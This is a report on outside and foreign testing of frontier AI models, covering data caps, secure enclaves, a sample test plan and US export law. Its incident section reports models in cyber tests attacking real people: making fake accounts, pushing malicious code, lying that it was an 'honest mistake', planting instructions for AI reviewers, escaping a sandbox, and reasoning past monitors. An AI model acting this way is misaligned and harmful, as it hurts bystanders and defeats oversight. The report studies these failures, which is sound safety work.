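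A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights because they are so large. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An intruder with an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in about 13 minutes. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, the copy would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Even if the intruder compressed the weights to half a byte each, it would take 500 days, long enough that the developer could notice and the model could become outdated.

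The same cap does nothing against misuse through ordinary prompts, because harmful text takes up so little data. One gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens, at about four bytes per token. A 20-kilobyte program that exploits a software flaw would use one fifty-thousandth of the day's allowance, and a cap tight enough to stop that program would also stop the test. The daily one-gigabyte cap also wouldn't prevent a rival from training its own model on the answers.

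A cap of this size also suits a separate test system better than a public service, because a million customers who each received 10 kilobytes of text a day would together need ten times that amount. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so data can leave only by routes the company has approved.

### Secure enclaves

A developer may prefer to give access to a model's internals only on its own premises. Charnock and colleagues list on-site reading rooms, escorts and staff screening, all of which other industries use. The tester then has to bring its methods into the developer's building, and a government institute that draws on secret intelligence may refuse to do that.

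A secure enclave could let the developer keep its weights secret and the tester keep its questions secret. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a test in an enclave works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have chosen.

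Either side may also want to hide some of its code. The other side can accept this if the software verifies that the hidden code uses only approved operations, such as calculations that cannot send data out.

AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two pilots in 2026 with real secrets, both on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one, AVERI, a nonprofit for independent AI audits (Fortune, 2026), used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In the other, Singapore's institute used its own prompts about harmful content. Neither tester could see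 the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

The encryption need not slow the model much. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1–3% on newer chips with well-configured software, but 30–40% with some standard set-ups. Training slowed by 10–13%, which matters to a tester who wants to fine-tune the model. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they did not check whether the protection holds.

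Model size is a harder problem. The Gemini pilot ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 such chips. Asad and Grunseid's machine had eight chips with about 183 gigabytes each, enough to hold the weights of a model that size, but the largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters.

The pilot also required more trust in Google than the method ideally would. Google could not rebuild all its code from public components in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave should protect its users from the machine's owner, so a test on someone else's cloud would be more convincing.

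Even a perfect enclave would not stop misuse, because the developer cannot see when a tester asks for something like a working cyberattack. The two sides could agree to release only total scores, which would keep the attack inside the enclave, but AVERI's staff needed to read the answers to grade them. Enclaves therefore suit tests whose questions must stay secret better than tests that could produce dangerous answers. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on secure testing methods that could inform voluntary standards.

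### A ten-day test

Suppose a foreign institute with eight testers gets an unreleased model for ten working days, half the time the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The hypothetical plan below combines controls that developers and testers already use with some that have only been proposed.

| Days | Who uses which version | Where it runs | What is logged | What leaves the building |
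|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two engineers; cyber safeguards off | Model on the developer's servers, its commands in the institute's sandbox | Institute records the model's attempts to escape | Confirmation that the sandbox held |
| 2–4 | All eight testers; launch version, safeguards on | Developer's servers, reached from the institute's offices | Developer records account, time and volume; institute keeps the full text | Descriptions of jailbreaks, encrypted, to the developer |
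| 3–8 | Four testers with extra clearance; cyber safeguards off | As on day 1, with no internet | As above, and institute monitors every command live | Scores; any exploits stay in an encrypted store |
| 6–7 | Two specialists; model internals | A room at the developer's offices | Developer records every file opened and analysis run | Notes that both sides have checked |
| 9–10 | Nobody; the accounts closed on day 8 | Institute's offices | Institute records what it deletes | Report to the developer and to the institute's government |

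The cyber tests take up most of the schedule. Ten attempts at each of two cyber ranges, with 100 million tokens per attempt, use 2 billion tokens. If the developer caps use at 500 million tokens a day, the tests take four of the six days set aside. If a faulty set-up spoils the results from one range, repeating its tests takes the remaining two days. The plan leaves no time for the several weeks of specialist work that AISI would want after finding a large increase in ability.

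The developer is most exposed on days 3 to 8, when four people can ask for working exploits and it can see only how much they use the model. It could insist on recording the full text of their exchanges with the model, but that would reveal the institute's methods to it.

### Why nationality is harder to check than identity

A developer can verify the identity of each of the eight testers by comparing their face with their passport, and then issue them a physical login key. Nationality is harder to establish, because a passport shows one nationality but does not rule out a second. A rule based on nationality must therefore specify which passport counts, and how to treat a foreigner with permanent residence. A user's internet address gives a rough location, but it is easy to disguise and does not indicate citizenship. Many accounts also belong to organisations, whose staff change without the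 developer knowing.

With eight testers, the institute's government can settle these questions during security vetting, and the developer can rely on the government's findings. A developer has no such vetting to rely on for a service with millions of users. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality when a US order required it to exclude foreigners in June 2026. A nationality rule can also deprive a test of expertise, for example if a British institute has to leave out a French specialist it has already vetted.

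### Standards for outside testers

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that there were no prescribed standards for outside assessments. AEF-1, a standard published that year, sets minimum operating conditions and calls for "sufficient technical access" to whatever the evaluator is assessing. Charnock and colleagues object that the standard doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary.

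In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers. The network consists of government institutes from ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. The guide covers tests that software can grade, mostly of what a model knows or can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of agents, and refers readers elsewhere for advice on configuring a sandbox.

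Developers largely set the terms for cyber tests run with a model's safeguards off. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator checks whether the test environment is safe.

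## What has gone wrong when models were tested without enough containment?

Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had attacked people or companies unconnected with the tests. The charge that foreign testing is "uncontrolled" can refer to three risks: a model can act outside the limits of its test, outsiders can get hold of the tester's access, or the tester's findings can leak. All three disclosures concerned the first risk.

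### The AISI test

To compare a new cyber range with an older one, AISI ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents open internet access, as was then its practice, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It did not tell the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. Until then, it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

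In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that its target took software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched there for a project to exploit. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had no connection with the test, and submitted a change containing malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victims will install themselves.

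Mythos 5 also created several false identities and used them to press the developer to accept the change. A member of the public grew suspicious, examined the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again. It continued until it used up its token allowance, and nobody accepted the change.

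In six of the other eight Mythos 5 runs, which were less dramatic, the model repeatedly guessed at a password for the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that review code. It also put malware on a file-sharing service and tried to log in to a real developer's account. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and used accounts it had left behind.

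AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it said a few actions had limited effects. It also acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, rather than because of any technical barrier. The agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July, but AISI's security staff did not notice until the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. The test itself was not monitored while it ran.

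Errors in the test contributed to the attacks. Some prompts wrongly told the agent that the network it needed for the intended solution was off limits, and in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model tried to attack that network. But the faulty prompts don't explain every attack, because in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI then searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

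### Did the model think its victims were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings on 23 October.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the incident. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 facts indicating that the developer was a real person uninvolved in the test and that the internet connection was genuine, and let the model continue. Another AI system simulated the websites' replies, so nothing reached the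 real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in all 25 runs that included all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues treat those three runs as a cause for concern, and a 12% failure rate is too high for a tester to rely on the prohibition. But the fall from 25 to 3 shows that a plain prohibition usually stopped the model, even though evidence that a real person would suffer made no difference to its actions. That supports Anthropic's advice to testers to phrase limits as instructions.

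The researchers also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file written for an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers have such a file. Another was circular: the exercise must have a solution and no other route was left, so the developer must be part of the exercise.

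Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Lack of ability probably does not explain the errors, because weaker Anthropic models made fewer of them. The evidence about training is indirect, since AISI did not have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Most of the other models in the replays also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

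### Other models in the same position

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Each challenge had a permitted target, but the model was also able to attack third parties.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
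| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate can understate the risk. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it gave up mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if the runs had been longer.

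The newest Claude models did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models raised it far more often.

In September, Anthropic reported that in its own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time when given a hacking challenge that had no permitted solution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. These newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in both sets of tests, but the gap between 30% and 1% suggests that nobody can yet say how often they would attack outsiders in a real test that went wrong.

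Both organisations accepted some responsibility, even though AISI had an interest in blaming the model and Anthropic in blaming the test. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. In August, Anthropic attributed this incident and those in its own tests partly to faults in its models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

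### What AISI and Anthropic changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them.

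While the riskiest tests were on hold, AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in an entirely simulated environment before the model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attacks on outsiders by this model than by earlier OpenAI models. Simulation removes the danger to bystanders, but in 89% of runs the model's output correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do on a real network.

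AISI's new precautions have to contain increasingly capable models. By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

Anthropic stopped outside testers from running cyber tests on its unreleased models until they had agreed to new rules, and briefly stopped its own cyber tests. It built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before the command runs. It also paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Its pre-release tests now include a challenge that has no permitted solution.

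Some of Anthropic's monitors check a model's written reasoning after a run for signs of sabotage or recklessness. Anthropic tried new versions of these monitors on an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, and they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

### Anthropic's tests reached real companies

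That earlier incident happened in a test Anthropic had commissioned. In late July, after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own models, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

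The contractor Irregular had built the tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open, according to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026). The models therefore did not need to "break out" of isolation, as some press reports said they had.

During a test, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It found the real company and recognised that it was real, but assumed it was a permitted target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within an hour. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it realised they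 were real. Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most replays.

These attacks did more damage than the one at AISI and took longer to discover. The earliest of the three was in April. Two of the organisations had not detected anything when Anthropic notified them on 27 July, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*.

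Anthropic then found that its first search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident in January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

It also withdrew its first explanation, from July, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. The same caution applies to any tester's early account of an incident.

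### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated sandbox during a cyber test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Early commentary, including that of Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, assumed that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

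OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

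### Are foreign testers a special risk?

Comparing AISI's attack rate directly with Anthropic's is unfair to AISI. Agents attacked outsiders in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%, while Anthropic's first search found six such runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%. But Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model might have reached the internet, whereas all of AISI's agents had open access. AISI also gave more than a third of its runs to Mythos 5, the model most likely to attack.

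AISI opened the internet connection on purpose, Irregular and Anthropic left one open by mistake, and OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. These causes had little to do with nationality. Keeping the tests offline would probably have prevented AISI's and Anthropic's incidents, but a sealed environment can also fail, as OpenAI's did. Järviniemi and colleagues add that models from Meta and Google have been involved in similar incidents.

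AISI's record is better than the developers' in some respects. No known break-in resulted from its test, its staff noticed the activity within three days, and it published an account a week later. But it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and its worst mistake was not revisiting that decision quickly enough as models improved, a delay it has admitted.

A foreign tester creates some difficulties of its own when something goes wrong. The developer depends on the tester to tell it what its model has done, and the report may come late. Legal remedies are also weaker. California can sue OpenAI, but foreign governments are generally immune from suit in American courts, with some exceptions, so the victim of a British government test might have to seek redress in Britain. The incident-reporting duty that the US government announced in October may help more with late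 reports than with weak legal remedies.

These are reasons to agree in advance on who reports what and who pays for any damage. They are weaker reasons to stop foreign testing altogether, because the same models attacked outsiders when American companies tested them.

### Stolen access and leaked findings

The testers in these incidents had permission to use the models, so none of the incidents involved stolen access to a model, but they show how a model acting outside its test could lead to it. A tester reaches a hosted model with a secret key, and an agent that could read the key and use the internet could also publish it. That is one reason to keep keys out of the sandbox, as Anthropic now requires. The danger is realistic, given that Mythos 5 got into the security company's database with login details leaked from an infected machine.

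Anthropic has treated theft and misuse of its models as a growing threat. In April it judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. A careful company would take these precautions even if attempts to steal access were rare, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts happen. They also protect only Anthropic's own systems, and an attacker could target a tester or partner instead.

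AISI's incident came closer to the third risk, a leak of findings. Its agents left messages and other material from the test on a public website, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it. Judging by what is known of the messages, they would have been much less useful to an attacker than a working jailbreak or a list of a classifier's weak points. But the agents posted them without a tester's approval, so a rule about what staff may publish would not have stopped them.

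Investigating an incident also means sharing sensitive records. The transcripts of the AISI runs contain details of the attacks and of the people the model targeted, so AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a few researchers on each side would see them in full, while a larger group worked from redacted copies. Anthropic published the transcript of the malicious package incident so that others could build on its analysis. Publication lets outsiders check Anthropic's conclusions, but also study how the attack worked.

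## Does US export law cover the use of a model from abroad?

US export law clearly covers sending a copy of a model's weights to another country. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers someone abroad sending prompts to a model running in the United States and reading the answers. AISI's tests, Project Glasswing and ordinary subscriptions all depend on this kind of hosted access.

### How the rules fit together

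The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Congress's audit office, it authorises the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, along with some high-risk activities of US persons, mostly through the Commerce Department (GAO, 2026). Commerce's export office, BIS, does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). The State Department controls weapons and related technical data under the separate International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

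BIS's *Part 734* sets the scope of the EAR broadly. Unless an exclusion applies, every item in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so is every item of US origin, wherever it is. But an item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one.

To find out whether it needs a licence, an exporter classifies the item. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code such as 4E001, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (a D would mean software). Anything subject to the EAR but missing from the list is "EAR99", and can usually go abroad without a licence unless the destination, recipient or intended use is restricted. An exporter that isn't sure can ask BIS to classify the item or give an advisory opinion. An exporter that needs a licence applies through BIS's website, describing the item, the recipient and the use.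 BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

"Export" has two main meanings in the EAR. One is sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including over a network. The other is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules call a deemed export. They treat it as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a release to a Russian who later became British counts as an export to the United Kingdom. Foreign persons are broadly people who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees, along with foreign organisations.

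A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, as when a British institute forwards a model's weights to its Australian counterpart. Showing controlled technology to a French colleague in London could in principle also count as a reexport. But BIS exempts sharing with long-term employees who are nationals only of close US partners, if their employer may lawfully have the technology and shares it with them in one of those countries.

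In the EAR, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form that a computer runs. An American company can therefore give a compiled program to a foreign person in Chicago without exporting it, but emailing the same program to London is an export.

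The EAR does not cover published material, with a few exceptions. Technology and software count as published once the public can get them with no restriction on passing them on, for example from a library or an open website.

### Letters that bind one company

BIS usually changes licence requirements by publishing a rule. It can move faster by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified item, user or use. The requirement binds only that company and takes effect at once. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first.

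Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons programmes, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Public restrictions often followed. The June 2026 letter that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models was of the same kind but did not target particular customers, and Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented.

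The Act also makes such a letter hard to fight in court. It exempts Commerce's export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets companies challenge decisions as arbitrary. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the Act. The definition of "export" is therefore unusually important, because a company may be able to argue that Commerce exceeded those powers by issuing an order about something that isn't an export.

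### Using software without receiving it

In January 2009, BIS answered five questions about renting out computing power over a network. It concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any controlled goods, software or technology. According to DeButts (2014), a lawyer at DLA Piper, if users then move controlled data across a border, the provider is not the exporter and does not have to police them. One of the five questions was whether the provider had to ask about its customers' nationality. If the service is outside the EAR, the provider has little reason under those rules to ask.

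In a 2011 opinion, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider whose foreign network staff might see controlled data stored by customers was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog objected that someone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology can be a deemed exporter without being an exporter. This is a good objection because the deemed-export rule exists to cover releases in which nothing leaves the country. An AI developer would be unwise to rely on the BIS opinion for its own foreign engineers.

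The closest precedent for hosted models came in November 2014, when BIS considered an online store whose customers used programs in the cloud without downloading them, and applied its earlier reasoning. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* welcomed the result but noted that Treasury sanctions could still bar an American company from providing the service to someone in Iran.

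*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, describes BIS's position over these years. A company could host commercial or dual-use software on an American server for foreign users without this counting as an export, so long as the users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The condition on controlled technology matters more for an AI model than for the software of 2014, such as a spreadsheet program, because a model can give users technical information they did not already have.

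### The short life of a control on weights

The cloud opinions left BIS free to control the weights themselves, and it did so in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That much training would take almost four months on 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

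The licence requirement was worldwide, but the rule exempted organisations based in 18 partner countries and territories: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Applications for other destinations faced a presumption of refusal. A British government laboratory could therefore have received a controlled model's weights without a licence, but the institutes in India and Singapore would have needed one.

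BIS also tried to prevent companies from avoiding the control by training models elsewhere. The rule covered weights produced abroad with controlled American chips, including fine-tuned versions. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* told cloud companies to treat helping certain foreign companies train a model of this size as a warning sign. But the new entry controlled transfers of weights, so it did not cover a customer who only sent prompts to a hosted model and received no weights.

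Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The published EAR still included the provision on foreign-trained weights in April 2026, and BIS did not formally remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement. So when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, weights still had an entry on the control list, though BIS had promised not to enforce it.

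### What does a foreign user receive?

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that ordinary use of a hosted model releases nothing, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The wording of the EAR supports this, since an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code.

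The argument is stronger for customers than for some testers. A tester with grey-box or white-box access may see how the model works, which is much closer to an inspection that reveals technology. If BIS lists the technology involved, the deeper access that testers most want could therefore be the kind most likely to need a licence.

Commerce could answer that a user who collects enough responses can train a rival model on them (distillation) and so obtain much of the original's ability. The essay argues that people can also reverse-engineer object code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes it. That is a fair answer for a foreigner in the United States, but it helps less with a user in London, because sending object code abroad is an export. A better answer for the London user is that the rival model is a new item made abroad and the original weights never moved.

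The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion for published software because Fable 5 was so widely available. This argument looks weaker, since Anthropic sold the use of Fable 5 to the public but did not give the public the software or allow anyone to pass it on.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes this as a sign that existing law may not cover such use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures also pass laws to settle doubts about what existing law covers.

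### When the answer itself is controlled

A model's answer does leave the country, and it can contain controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such answers, because the EAR and the ITAR both define controlled information by what it is for, regardless of who or what wrote it. A missile guidance design from a chatbot is as useful to a foreign army as the same design from an engineer.

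The Law Reform Institute tested whether this happens in practice. With an ITAR expert, it asked public models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without jailbreaks. In at least one category, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and it kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the results were.

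Just Security regards the developer as the exporter because the developer decides who may use the model and with what safeguards. In civil cases the government does not have to prove intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The exclusion for published material would cover many answers, because models are trained largely on public text. It would not cover new technical information that a model produced by combining public sources, and a private reply to one user is not itself a publication.

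This theory fits the wording of the EAR well, but it covers much less than all foreign use. The EAR do not cover information that is not "technology", such as a contract summary or a holiday plan, and even controlled technology needs a licence only for some destinations. The controls on hacking tools are narrower still. Since 2022 the EAR have controlled technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Detailed instructions for building an attack tool might therefore need a licence if sent to an unknown user abroad, but not if sent to the maintainer of the vulnerable software as part of a report.

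A developer also can't easily determine which answers need a licence as the model generates them. An expert may need hours to classify a piece of technical information, and the need for a licence also depends on the recipient's location and nationality, which users can lie about. These difficulties could lead a cautious developer to block too much. They could also be used to argue for banning foreign users altogether, but Harvard Law Review points out that the June letter named the models and did not identify any controlled outputs. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as a preventive measure, on the grounds that the model's safeguards cannot stop the dangerous answers. The ban's legality would then depend heavily on a technical dispute about jailbreaks.

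### Does the Act reach further than the regulations?

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Both points are sound, but they concern what kinds of things the government may control. They do not show that using a program remotely counts as exporting it.

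The Act does leave Commerce some room, because its definition of "export" lists only what the term "includes", namely sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. BIS could argue that the word "includes" allows it to add remote use by regulation, but it had not done so when it wrote to Anthropic. Commerce also cited a section of the Act that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but these too are controls on exporting, reexporting or transferring the technology.

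Some restrictions in the EAR apply even without an export. They limit what US persons anywhere in the world may do to support nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes and certain foreign military-intelligence users. A developer that knowingly ran its model for a foreign missile programme could break these rules even if no controlled item left the country. But the rules cover only a short list of activities, which would not normally include safety tests by a British institute or coding help for a German bank.

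A provision that BIS added in December 2024 may offer a more promising argument that export law covers use from abroad. Software licence keys now need an export licence whenever the software they unlock does, and a login to a hosted model resembles a key in that it lets someone use a program. However, BIS seems to have written the provision for customers who already hold the software or hardware that the key unlocks. The argument also still depends on a separate control on the model, because a key needs an export licence only if the software does.

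Treasury's powers are better suited to services than Commerce's. Its sanctions on Russia, imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), already cover some cloud services. Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce can borrow this approach, because Commerce's powers come from a different statute. But Treasury would face a limit that Commerce does not, because IEEPA protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

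Under the current regulations, Commerce has a stronger case for controlling particular answers or dangerous users than for treating every foreign prompt as an export. It could strengthen its position by changing the definition of "export", which would bind every developer, not just one.

### Four cases

| Case | Is it an export? | Does it normally need a licence, as of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
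| A developer sends weights to a laboratory in London | Yes | Probably not, unless BIS finds that the model fits another entry on the control list |
| A tester in London sends prompts to a model on American servers | Not of the model, on BIS's older view, though some answers may be | Only for answers containing technology that needs a licence for Britain |
| A foreign employee works on a model in San Francisco | Yes, if the work reveals technology or source code; doubtful if the employee only sends prompts | Only if the technology needs a licence for the employee's country |
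| A developer publishes the weights online | No, because published software is generally outside the EAR | No, for any country |

The law is poorly matched to the risks. A developer can never recall a copy of the weights, yet sending one to London probably needs no licence now that the 4E091 control has gone. An is-informed letter could impose a licence requirement overnight, and it would have a stronger legal basis than a letter about hosted access, because sending weights abroad is clearly an export.

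Sending model weights to a British server and storing them there does not count as an export if the developer encrypts them end to end to the required standard and gives no third party the means to decrypt them. But a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, so this exemption probably would not cover a test in a secure enclave in Britain, even if the British testers could never see the weights.

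The answer for the employee in San Francisco depends largely on whether weights count as technology or as object code. BIS treated them as technology in 2025, and Rozenshtein takes the same view. If they are right, the exclusion for object code does not apply, and a control on weights would affect a company's foreign researchers but not its foreign customers. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

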